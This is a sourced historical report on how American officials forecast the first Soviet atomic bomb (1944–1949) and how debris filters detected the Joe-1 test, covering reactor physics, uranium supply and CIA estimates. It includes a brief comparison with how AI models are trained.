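# American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb, its detection in 1949, and the comparison with AI

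## How a plutonium bomb is made and what traces it leaves

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Its builders called the device RDS-1, and American intelligence called the test Joe-1. The test ended the monopoly on atomic bombs that the United States had held since 1945. That July, the official American estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible.

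The Soviet Union did not announce the test. But on 3 September an American weather-reconnaissance plane, a WB-29, flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters meant to catch bomb debris, and technicians found the filters radioactive after it landed. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents, traces the weeks of further flights and laboratory work that led up to President Truman's public announcement on 23 September. The American government had badly misjudged the date of the first Soviet test, but it learned of the test within weeks. Both the mistaken forecast and the detection go back to how plutonium is produced. Forecasters counted uranium because a plutonium programme consumes hundreds of tons of it, and the filters worked because an atomic explosion scatters a mixture of radioactive atoms that no other event produces.

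This report refers often to four American organisations. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, gathered foreign intelligence and brought together intelligence from other departments. Its Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) wrote national intelligence estimates from 1946 to 1950, at first as part of the CIA's short-lived predecessor. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the American bomb laboratories and plants in 1947 from the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime bomb programme. AFOAT-1 was a secret Air Force office in charge of detecting foreign atomic tests.

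### Why a reactor needs a moderator and pure materials

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry but slightly different masses. About 0.7% is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split in two. This is called fission, and it releases a great deal of energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. In a lump of natural uranium, the reaction dies out because the far more common uranium-238 captures neutrons without splitting.

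One way round the difficulty is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium. Chemical methods cannot separate the isotopes, so enrichment plants must use their tiny difference in mass, at enormous cost. The alternative is to leave the uranium as it is and slow the neutrons. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020), a survey of some ninety early reactors and test assemblies, neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million metres per second. Once they have slowed to a couple of thousand, an atom of uranium-235 is over 200 times as likely to split as an atom of uranium-238 is to capture them. Natural uranium holds about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, so fission is about 200/142, or 1.4, times as likely as capture by uranium-238.

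The material that slows the neutrons is called the moderator. Its atoms must be light, because a neutron loses more speed when it hits something close to its own mass, and they must absorb few neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Graphite, a crystalline form of carbon, and heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, both work. A natural-uranium reactor is essentially a large body of moderator with lumps or rods of uranium spaced throughout it.

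Whether such an assembly runs depends on a single number, *k*, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. It has to reach 1. Hayes (2017), in *Applications of Nuclear Physics*, writes it as a product of six factors:

*k* = η × *f* × *p* × ε × *P*(fast) × *P*(slow)

Here η is the number of new neutrons for each neutron that the fissile atoms absorb; *f* is the share of slow neutrons absorbed by those atoms rather than by anything else in the reactor; and *p* is the share of neutrons that slow down without being captured. The factor ε accounts for the few extra neutrons from fissions that fast neutrons cause in uranium-238, and the two *P*s are the chances that a fast or a slow neutron does not leak out. A small assembly leaks so many neutrons that a graphite reactor cannot run on a few tons of natural uranium, however skilled its builders are. Impurities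 that absorb neutrons lower *f*.

There is little room for such losses. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group, working towards the first American reactor, measured a *k* of about 0.87 in a test pile with uranium oxide packed in iron cans, and about 0.918 after replacing the cans with pressed lumps. They first passed 1 with a batch of very pure oxide. Their best test pile, which included uranium metal, reached about 1.09. Reed cautions that physicists often quoted these early values as if the pile were infinitely large, with no leakage.

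German physicists had the same problem but drew a different conclusion. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons travel in graphite before capture and got about 35 centimetres instead of the correct 50 or so. He judged graphite useless, and the German project turned to scarce heavy water from Norway. Boron and cadmium in his sample are usually blamed for the error, though nobody at the time analysed it closely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) suggests that the cause may have mattered little, because the purest graphite obtainable in Germany was apparently unfit for a reactor anyway.

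### From ore to metal

Most uranium ores contain well under 1% uranium. A mill crushes the rock, dissolves out the uranium and recovers a concentrate, which yields uranium oxide (U3O8). Intelligence analysts counted ore stocks as U3O8, which is about 85% uranium by weight.

Turning the oxide into reactor-grade metal is harder. The metallurgist Frank Spedding explained the process to American intelligence, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the CIA's first atomic analysts. Heating uranium oxide with calcium always gave a poor product. Heating uranium fluoride with calcium gave excellent metal, because the calcium took up the fluorine and left the uranium behind. American plants used magnesium instead of calcium because it was cheaper. Whichever metal was used had to be extremely pure, since traces of vanadium, manganese or, worst of all, boron would pass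 into the uranium and absorb neutrons. Large orders for distilled calcium were therefore a possible clue to a reactor programme.

How pure the uranium must be also depends on the moderator. A heavy-water reactor tolerates many more impurities than a graphite one. According to Lowenhaupt, uranium that met a reasonable specification for a heavy-water reactor would have kept a graphite reactor from running. Someone who knew the specification could in principle have inferred the type of reactor.

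### How much uranium a bomb takes

When uranium-238 captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within minutes or hours to neptunium-239 and over the following days to plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 is useful to a bomb-maker because it splits as readily as uranium-235 does and chemists can separate it from uranium, which is a different element.

How much plutonium a reactor makes depends on its power. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) says the first Soviet production reactor, Reactor A, initially made about 0.1 kilograms a day from 100 megawatts of heat, or roughly a gram per megawatt-day. The earlier Soviet research reactor, F-1, ran steadily at 24 kilowatts. At the same rate per megawatt, it would have needed nearly 700 years to make 6 kilograms, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. A country that wants a plutonium bomb must therefore build a reactor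 thousands of times more powerful than a research reactor like F-1 and find enough uranium to fill it. The American model, the B Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, held 200 tons of uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *B Reactor*.

| Reactor | First ran | Moderator | Uranium load | Power (heat) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor, Hanford | September 1944 | 1,200 tons of graphite | 200 tons | 250 MW | Department of Energy |
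| F-1, Moscow | December 1946 | 400 tons of graphite | 50 tons | 0.024 MW | Reed |
| Reactor A, Urals | June 1948 | 1,050 tons of graphite | 120–130 tons | 100 MW | Diakov |
| OK-180, Urals | October 1951 | 37.4 tons of heavy water | 15 tons | 100 MW | Diakov |

(The B Reactor figures are presumably in American short tons, which are about a tenth lighter than metric ones.) The last two rows matter for forecasts based on uranium, because OK-180 made about as much plutonium a day as Reactor A did at first, with roughly an eighth of the uranium. A forecaster cannot tell the size of the first load without knowing the moderator, though heavy water is slow and costly to make.

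The amount of uranium that must pass through the reactor for each bomb is different from the reactor's load. Reactor A at first yielded about 100 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium. An account hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the Soviet core as a ball 10 centimetres across, which would weigh about 8 kilograms if it were solid and made of the usual alloy. At Reactor A's early yield, 6 to 8 kilograms of plutonium would require 60 to 80 tons of uranium, or a little more allowing for losses in the chemistry. The American estimate of mid-1949 assumed a higher yield of 200 to 400 grams per ton, which reduces the requirement to 15 to 40 tons.

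For a first bomb, the main hurdle is getting enough uranium to load the reactor. Reactor A needed 120 to 130 tons of metal before it could run as designed, or roughly 140 to 155 tons of oxide if nothing was lost in processing. According to the same account, this took all the uranium then available in the country. A large arsenal requires much more. Lowenhaupt recalls that the mid-1949 estimators imagined, as a long-range Soviet target, two reactors of Hanford's type using about 500 tons a year on top of 200 tons for the first loading. At the yields they assumed, that programme would have produced between a dozen and thirty-odd bombs a year. A uranium shortage could therefore rule out such a programme without delaying a first test.

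### From reactor to bomb

Uranium stayed in the Hanford reactor for about six weeks, according to Hayes. The fuel then sat under water for two to three months while its heat and the worst of its radioactivity decreased, according to the National Park Service. In the early Soviet cycle, fuel spent about 100 days in the reactor and 30 to 40 days in the pool.

The next step is to separate the plutonium chemically from the rest of the fuel. At 100 grams per ton, it makes up one part in ten thousand and is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so operators have to work by remote control behind thick shielding. The wartime American method used two chemical states of plutonium, one that drops out of solution and one that stays dissolved. Chemists switched the plutonium between these states and filtered each time, removing the uranium at one step and the waste at another.

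Reactor plutonium also contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off about 920 neutrons per gram every second. These neutrons ruled out the simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of metal into another, because the chain reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. *The Test*, Groves's report as head of the Manhattan Project, describes the first trial on 16 July 1945, on top of a 100-foot steel tower.

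That was less than ten months after the B Reactor started up. The Soviet Reactor A first sustained a chain reaction on 10 June 1948. Corrosion and water leaks became so frequent that its operators shut it down in January 1949 for repairs that lasted until late March, but the test still came less than fifteen months after start-up. Most of the wait for a bomb is therefore over once a production reactor is running, so a forecast that gets the reactor's date wrong will get the bomb's date wrong by about as much.

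### Fission products and the debris of an explosion

The two pieces of a split nucleus are called fission products. They can be atoms of dozens of different elements, including barium, strontium and iodine. Most are radioactive, which means that they eventually decay, giving off radiation and turning into different atoms. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but a large number of identical atoms decays at a predictable rate. The half-life is the time in which half of them decay, and after a time *t* the fraction left is (½) raised to the power *t* divided by the half-life. Barium-140 has a half-life of just under 13 days, so about three quarters of it is left after five days and only a tenth after six weeks. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years. Because each kind of atom decays at its own rate, the proportions in a sample change over time, and chemists can use them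 to work out the sample's age.

A reactor produces the same substances but keeps nearly all of them sealed inside its metal-clad fuel. Some evidence still escapes. Reactor A drew in outside water, pumped it through the core and discharged it warm into basins, and a separation plant releases radioactive gases when it dissolves spent fuel. These effects are physical signatures, which an outsider with the right instrument can measure without anyone's consent. But the warming is local, and the wind quickly thins the gases.

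An open-air explosion releases all its debris into the atmosphere. A bomb of Nagasaki's size splits about a kilogram of plutonium in around a millionth of a second. The fireball vaporises the rest of the bomb and, if it goes off near the ground, the tower and some of the soil. It then rises several kilometres because it is much hotter than the surrounding air. As it cools, the vapour condenses into particles with fission products in and on them. The coarse particles fall close to the site within hours. The finest, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, sink so slowly that they can drift for weeks until rain brings them down. At the latitude of Kazakhstan, the prevailing winds carry them east over the Pacific, across North America and on towards Europe.

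Debris from a bomb becomes extremely diluted as it spreads, but it contains a great many atoms. Spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, the fragments from one kilogram of split plutonium would amount to about 20 billion atoms above every square metre. The real cloud is patchy, much of it falls early, and the short-lived atoms soon decay. But a radiation counter can register single decays, and a plane that forces air through filter paper for hours collects particles from a very large volume. Technicians measured the papers' radioactivity in counts per minute, the number of decays the counter registered each minute. In September 1949 debris from Joe-1 turned up in the air over the North Pacific and north of Scotland, as Burr recounts, and the US Navy also found it in rainwater.

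### What AI training takes and yields

Training an AI model also turns a large industrial input into a small product. A developer installs many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which supplies them with electricity and cooling, and runs them for weeks or months on text and other data. The chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, a long list of numbers, to improve its answers. The total number of calculations, called the training compute, depends on how many chips there are, how fast they work and how long they run. The resulting file of weights fits on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

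## First forecasts and the attempt to control uranium, 1944–1946

### Forecasts before the first intelligence estimate

American officials were forecasting a Soviet bomb before the United States had built its own. On 19 September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the government's wartime research, approached the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, about postwar atomic policy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that they wanted the government to release selected information about the bomb because they thought a free country could not keep the secret for long. Stimson urged them to set out their ideas. According to the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), they estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an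 international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant in the world.

If they were counting from the autumn of 1944, Bush and Conant were allowing for a Soviet bomb in 1947 or 1948, a year or two before the real one. But they were writing about what the Soviet Union could do, and a short American lead strengthened their case for early negotiation, so their figure seems more a warning than a best guess at the date.

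Stimson was vaguer when he briefed Harry Truman, the new president, on 25 April 1945. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) wrote that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually. Scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process, although few knew all of it, and the methods then in use required a great scientific and industrial effort.

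Four industrialists with first-hand knowledge of the American bomb project met the Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on postwar atomic policy, on 1 June 1945. According to OSTI, they were Walter Carpenter of DuPont, James White of Tennessee Eastman, George Bucher of Westinghouse and James Rafferty of Union Carbide. They were well placed to judge how long another country would need to build similar plants, since DuPont ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran enrichment plants in Tennessee. According to Atomic Archive, advisers that summer believed the American lead was three to ten years, which implied a Soviet bomb between 1948 and 1955.

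By late September the range had widened further. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, passed on the opinion of the scientists, industrialists and Army officers most closely involved in making the bomb. They had no doubt that the Soviet Union could produce atomic bombs without American help within "from four to twenty years", or between 1949 and 1965. Patterson argued that since the monopoly could hardly outlast twenty years, the United States should use the time to seek an agreement against an arms race. His argument holds for any date in the range, but the forecast would have been little help to an officer deciding when bombers or detection equipment had to be ready.

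Scientists outside government spoke more about Soviet ability than about when the first Soviet bomb would appear. In October 1945 Irving Langmuir, of General Electric's research laboratories, alarmed members of Congress with his reports on Soviet science, and people began to say that the Soviet Union might overtake the United States in science within twenty years. Other commentators granted that the Soviet Union, France and probably several smaller European countries had the scientific talent to repeat the American research. They expected the hard parts to be making the fissionable material and designing the bomb.

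### Groves's longer figure

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected a longer wait than Bush and Conant did, but accounts differ on how much longer. He is often credited with a forecast of twenty years. That figure matches the upper end of the range that Patterson reported, but Patterson did not say which expert had given it. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996), by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three scientists who worked on the Navy's search for bomb debris, says that in April 1947 Groves still thought the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb. It says that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, thought so too, while Naval Intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date. In public Groves did not always give a figure. On 11 December 1945 he told a meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren".

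Groves based his reasoning partly on the state of Soviet industry. In a 1948 magazine article, he wrote that the Soviet Union "does not have enough precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to the American achievement. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reproduces the remark from a later book by Richard Rhodes. Groves also knew that the Soviet Union was seeking information about the project. On 23 April 1945, he reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that Soviet diplomats and spies had been after details since early 1943. Even with this information, the Soviet Union would need uranium for a reactor, and Groves believed that he could keep most of the world's usable uranium out of Soviet hands.

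### The Combined Development Trust

In June 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement creating the Combined Development Trust to obtain uranium and other fissionable materials from outside American and British territory. Each government provided half of the Trust's $25 million fund. Groves was chairman, with the banker Sir Charles Hambro as his British deputy, and the other four members included a geologist and a mining operator. They answered to the Combined Policy Committee, on which American, British and Canadian officials supervised the joint atomic work.

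The Trust's main target was the Belgian Congo. According to Consortium News' *Atomic Bombings at 80* (2025), the Shinkolobwe mine there yielded ore with up to 65% uranium, compared with less than 1% at most other mines, including those in North America. Groves told Stimson that the Congo deposits were much richer and larger than the other known sources. In September 1944 the Belgian government agreed to a sale for immediate export and to controls on the remaining Congo ore for ten more years. The agreement, which appears in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, provided for a contract with the mine's selling agent, African Metals, for ore and concentrates containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide. This amount of oxide contains about 1,300 tons of uranium, roughly ten times the first load of the Soviet Reactor A.

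Part of the purpose was to secure supply, because Groves did not want the United States to come out of the war with its own ore and Canada's nearly used up. Under a July 1945 decision, described in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, all uranium the Trust received during the war went to American weapons, even though this left Britain with no reserve.

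After the war, denying ore to others mattered more. In early December 1945 Groves told the Combined Policy Committee that the Trust's policy was to mine the high-grade deposits, or at least control them, as early as possible. He hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that he was also seeking complete control of Portugal's deposits, which were large enough for "extensive experimental work" by whoever held them. In Brazil and the Indian state of Travancore, the two governments were trying to control sands containing thorium, another possible source of bomb material. When African Metals demanded a guarantee of its price in gold, which American law did not allow, the Trust agreed instead to a 15% premium on the American share. Groves asked the committee to restate the policy of exclusive control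 over raw materials everywhere. Patterson saw no alternative for the time being, and the others, including Bush, agreed.

Groves had just finished a survey of the world's uranium. *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945), his letter of 3 December summarizing the survey, divided the supply into three classes. He used "Trust group" to mean the United States, the British Empire and the countries whose ore they had secured.

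| Class of supply | Share of the Trust group | Share of others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing uranium | 97% | 3% |
| Large deposits of lower grade, fit for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be worked in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

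The 97% is a share of current output, not of the uranium in the ground or even of all the high-grade ore, and Groves called all his figures rough approximations. He also wrote that the Trust had no chance of controlling the world's entire supply. Still, he concluded that among outsiders only the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden had both the ore and the industry to challenge the Trust group in the near future. He thought Soviet ore was "far inferior" and in all probability would stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

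### The weak step

Groves's conclusion depended on that last condition. A company will not mine ore that costs more to process than the uranium will sell for, but a government that wants an atomic bomb has no market price to compare with its costs. Groves gave no reason in his letter to expect that the expense would deter Stalin's government.

Groves's own government had committed large resources to the bomb. As he had explained to Stimson in April, the leaders of the Manhattan Project decided in December 1942 to build three major plants, each using a different method, because they expected at least one method to fail. By the spring of 1945, the Tennessee site alone employed about 32,000 construction workers and 47,000 operators. The project was also already using poor ore. Groves named the Colorado plateau as one of its three sources, and if the figure in Consortium News is right for Colorado,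 that ore was less than 1% uranium.

Using poor ore would make a bomb programme slower and more expensive, but not impossible. If a mill lost no uranium, the 130 tons in Reactor A would require about 200 tons of the best Congo ore, 13,000 tons of ore containing 1% uranium, or 130,000 tons containing 0.1%. A fair-sized coal mine can raise 13,000 tons in a few weeks. Crushing and dissolving that much rock takes many more workers and chemicals than treating a few hundred tons of Congo ore, and real mills lose some of the uranium.

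Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. This was quite close to what Reactor A turned out to need, but 100 tons is a small amount for a country the size of the Soviet Union to find if it is willing to mine low-grade ore. In his letter, Groves assessed whether anyone could challenge the Trust group's "dominant position". That would take far more uranium than a first test, so his assessment was not a forecast of the first test.

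Groves's letter had given cost as the obstacle, but when the Combined Policy Committee discussed the letter, members heard that developing the low-grade deposits in the Soviet Union and Argentina would require "a revolution in extraction technique". Nothing in the letter supports that. When one member asked about rich ore, Groves replied that there was no evidence of any high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union, but the Trust's geologists could not enter the country. In the letter Groves had allowed for undiscovered uranium in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but not in the Soviet interior.

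The Trust did have some effect. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, agrees that the Soviet programme was handicapped by a lack of high-grade ore, which he defines as ore with 50% uranium or more. Groves's mistake was to treat this handicap as nearly insurmountable. His thinking could also have reached the new intelligence service, because many of the ORE analysts who later followed the Soviet programme had worked in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section.

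### ORE 3/1

The first official intelligence estimate of a Soviet bomb, dated 31 October 1946, was one paragraph in ORE 3/1, a short paper on several Soviet weapons programmes. According to Steury, who quotes the paragraph, ORE had very little evidence. Its analysts judged that the Soviet Union could probably have a bomb ready for production "at some time between 1950 and 1953" and that, if so, it could have a stockpile by 1956.

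They gave a single range, whereas the estimates from 1948 on gave both an earliest possible date and a most probable one. They also forecast production, which is a less clearly defined event than a first test. The range looks moderate next to the earlier guesses. It began two or three years after the date implied by Bush and Conant and ended well short of the twenty years in Patterson's memorandum.

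ORE's analysts said they based their forecast on the current estimate of Soviet science and industry, the past performance of Soviet scientists and of German scientists under Soviet control, and American experience, which they used as a guide to the pace of the work. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years from its founding in the summer of 1942 to its first test. A Soviet programme that began in earnest in August 1945 and kept the same pace would have had a bomb in 1948. The analysts' forecast of 1950 to 1953 in effect allowed the Soviet Union between four and eight years, but they did not show how they had arrived at the extra time.

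They wrote that any attempt to estimate Soviet production capacity over the next ten years was "at best educated guesswork". It had to rest on projection from known facts, past experience and "reasonable conjecture" rather than on evidence.

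## How the official estimate settled on 1953, 1947–1949

After ORE 3/1 gave a range of 1950 to 1953, Congress began asking for regular estimates. From December 1947 the CIA produced one about every six months, in consultation with the other agencies concerned. In a later history of the detection of Joe-1 for the CIA's in-house journal, Doyle Northrup, who had been AFOAT-1's technical director, and Donald Rock trace the series to prodding by Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme. By July 1949 the estimate came from the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee.

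The table lists the main estimates, together with one from June 1947 that predates the series and a British forecast.

| Estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950, as a worst case | None quoted | American pace from a first small reactor; too little ore for two large reactors |
| 15 December 1947 | "Almost certain" not before 1951 | "Cannot be estimated"; "doubtful" before 1953 | American, British and Canadian experience |
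| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | The same experience; a report of slow Soviet progress |
| British, 23 July 1948 | January 1951 (kind of date not specified) | None quoted | Limited supply of uranium |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the reactors used only heavy water | Mid-1953 | Proof of heavy-water production; a possible plutonium extraction plant |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | Unchanged; scale of low-grade mining unknown |

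Lowenhaupt quotes the June 1947 estimate, and Steury is the source for those of December 1947 and August 1949 and for the British date.

The CIA's memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, is dated 6 July 1948. The scanned original has that date, and Burr and Steury also give it. A transcript has 25 July, probably because the transcriber misread the letterhead, where the agency's postal address, Washington 25, D.C., comes immediately before the date. The transcript also omits the Navy from the list of departments whose intelligence staffs had agreed to the text. The memorandum summarised an estimate dated 1 July.

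### Ore, export controls and the American timetable

Most of the analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers. According to Steury, they had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, with some help from agents. Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible, so they tried to infer the state of the programme from things they thought they could measure from outside, such as industrial capacity, raw materials and the size of plants.

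Lowenhaupt adds that the army engineers who ran the section estimated as they would for a construction job, working out the shortest time it could take and then judging how far it was likely to slip. The two dates in the estimates from 1948 on seem to follow this method, with the earliest possible date as the minimum and the most probable date including the expected slippage. If so, the analysts allowed for three years of slippage, about as long as the whole Manhattan Project had taken. The July 1948 memorandum does not show how they arrived at that figure.

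The analysts took their uranium figures mostly from prewar geological surveys. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide available and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. Steury writes that by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals, of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. They did know that a search was under way. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had gone to the Soviet Union for a job interview and then fled west, reported that a former director of the Joachimsthal uranium mines in Czechoslovakia was prospecting near Tashkent.

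The second assumption was that export controls were working. From April 1946 the American government restricted sales to the Soviet Union of equipment that might help an atomic programme. A CIA report of 17 March 1948 relied heavily on these controls in concluding that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental equipment. But Steury, citing the same report, writes that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts seem to have inferred the shortage from the controls rather than observed it.

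The controls stopped some orders, but Soviet buyers still obtained a good deal. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes a purchasing group at Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. Investigators later identified about $3 million of its purchases as apparently meant for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium-ore waste. They recognised the pattern only after a Soviet defector arrived in 1950 with the names of the people involved. Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could say how much the controls had slowed the programme, if at all.

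The analysts based their timetable on American experience. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had made only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945. Thirty-one months from June 1947 is January 1950, the date the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

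The pilot reactor they had in mind, the Soviet F-1, had already started in December 1946, six months before the estimate. Adding the American interval of 31 months to that start date gives July 1949, the month before Joe-1. Steury argues that American experience did not offer a valid timeline, because it made no allowance for espionage, published information, German help or the certainty that a bomb would work. Yet the American interval was almost right, partly by luck. The Soviet Union went from pilot to production reactor in 18 months, against 21 for the Americans, but then took nearly 15 months to reach a test, against fewer than 10. Still, the analysts' worst case was much closer to the actual date than the most probable date they later adopted.

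### From no probable date to mid-1953

The December 1947 estimate moved away from the worst case. Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, told Hickenlooper and his colleagues that a Soviet bomb was almost certainly impossible before 1951 and doubtful before 1953. Steury thinks the analysts probably gave later dates because they trusted the export controls.

At least one senior intelligence officer objected. Northrup and Rock quote a Director of Intelligence who wrote that he found it difficult to appreciate the philosophy behind so optimistic a finding. He thought it would inevitably lull its readers into a feeling of false security and would certainly give them no incentive to act. We can't identify him from his title alone, because the July 1949 estimate lists the heads of both Army and Air Force intelligence as Director of Intelligence among its recipients, and other agencies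 may have used the title too.

He objected to the estimate's effect on its readers, which is not evidence about Soviet progress. Northrup and Rock remark drily that the intelligence community had not yet established that "incentive to action" was not its function. They have a point, since choosing a date to spur action makes an estimate less reliable. But a late date had practical consequences, because anyone building a detection system needed to know how soon the first test might come. The words "almost certain" gave them more assurance than the evidence supported.

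The July 1948 estimate brought the earliest possible date forward to mid-1950, although the memorandum to Truman called even that only "remotely possible". It also gave a most probable date for the first time, mid-1953. Steury describes the analysts as growing both more confident and more wrong-headed over the winter of 1947–48. This is fair for the most probable date, but the earliest possible date moved closer to the actual date of the first Soviet test.

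Hillenkoetter's memorandum does not explain why either date changed. According to the CIA, nothing received since December required a change in the argument, and the analysts still had to project Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience. They had also heard that slow progress had worried "the highest Soviet authority" the previous summer. This may have supported a late date, but the news was a year old. Reactor A had achieved its first chain reaction on 10 June 1948, less than four weeks before Hillenkoetter signed the memorandum.

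After more discussions with geologists, more reading and some reports from the field, the analysts also decided that they had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. They therefore raised their forecast of the number of bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1955, to at most 20 if it completed the first in 1953 and at most 50 if it completed the first in 1950. They did not connect the larger reserves to the date of the first bomb. Six months later the CIA reported that it did not have enough information to reappraise the earlier estimates.

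In a paper of 23 July 1948, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepared assessments for the government, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, mainly because it too believed that suitable uranium was scarce. American and British analysts both thought that the shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviet Union had gained from German scientists and from spying. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because by 1949 at the latest the two services were estimating Soviet mining and ore stocks together, and an error in those figures would have affected both forecasts.

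### The estimate of July 1949

The last full estimate before the test was the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July. The Air Force circulated it on 13 July. In a covering note on a State Department copy, R. Gordon Arneson, whose office represented the department on the committee, explained the basis for the figures.

Arneson wrote that for the first time the committee had reliable intelligence to support what had previously been educated guesses. He also wrote that because military planners used the estimates and wanted to be on the safe side, the committee deliberately assumed that the Soviet Union would solve its many remaining problems reasonably quickly. That would make the dates too early if anything, whereas the intelligence chief who objected in 1947 had thought the estimate falsely reassuring. Arneson's description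 fits the earliest possible date but is harder to reconcile with mid-1953, which Burr reports the committee kept as its most probable date.

The note gives ranges for uranium oxide. The right-hand column converts them to metal at 85% by weight, before any losses in processing.

| Soviet uranium supply, July 1949 estimate | Uranium oxide (tons) | Equivalent metal (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated stock | 1,325–2,150 | 1,130–1,830 |
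| Annual output, all sources | 570–850 | 480–720 |
| From Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany | 250–400 | 210–340 |
| From Czechoslovakia | 200–250 | 170–210 |
| From Poland and Bulgaria (by subtraction) | 20–50 | 15–40 |
| From the Soviet Union itself (by subtraction) | 100–150 | 85–130 |

The committee considered the lower figure for the stock the most probable and the higher one the maximum. More than four fifths of annual output came from outside the Soviet Union. Saxony supplied almost half, and Czechoslovakia about a third. The committee believed that the Soviet Union was hurriedly emptying the Saxon deposits and would exhaust them in about a year. It expected the Czechoslovak mines to run out between 1955 and 1957.

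The committee added future output to the existing stock and estimated a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957. The lower figures, carried forward on the same assumptions, come to around 2,900 tons, so the committee may have allowed for some loss in processing. More seriously, the total covered only mines already in operation and included nothing for new deposits, although the analysts had had to raise their estimate of Soviet reserves only a year before. In its report of 24 August, the CIA acknowledged part of this gap. It said that the Soviet Union was developing "various means" of using low-grade ore, but that the analysts could not estimate the scale.

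### Heavy water and the missing graphite

The new intelligence mainly concerned heavy water, the alternative to graphite as a moderator. Arneson wrote that the committee had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to produce it. He did not describe the proof, but earlier reports had also indicated Soviet work on heavy water. According to Lowenhaupt, Krebs said that the German chemist Max Vollmer and several assistants were working on production methods at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Analysts already knew of another German group, from the Leuna chemical works, continuing its wartime research on heavy water at an institute in Moscow.

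The committee had no comparable evidence of graphite. There were "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviet Union was making reactor-grade graphite or buying it abroad. But Arneson added that a graphite reactor could not be dismissed, and the estimate therefore had two earliest possible dates:

- If the Soviet Union was using only heavy-water reactors, it could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson called the stockpile of heavy water "the absolutely limiting factor".
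- If it might also have a graphite reactor, the shortage of heavy water no longer ruled out an earlier bomb, and the earliest possible date remained mid-1950.

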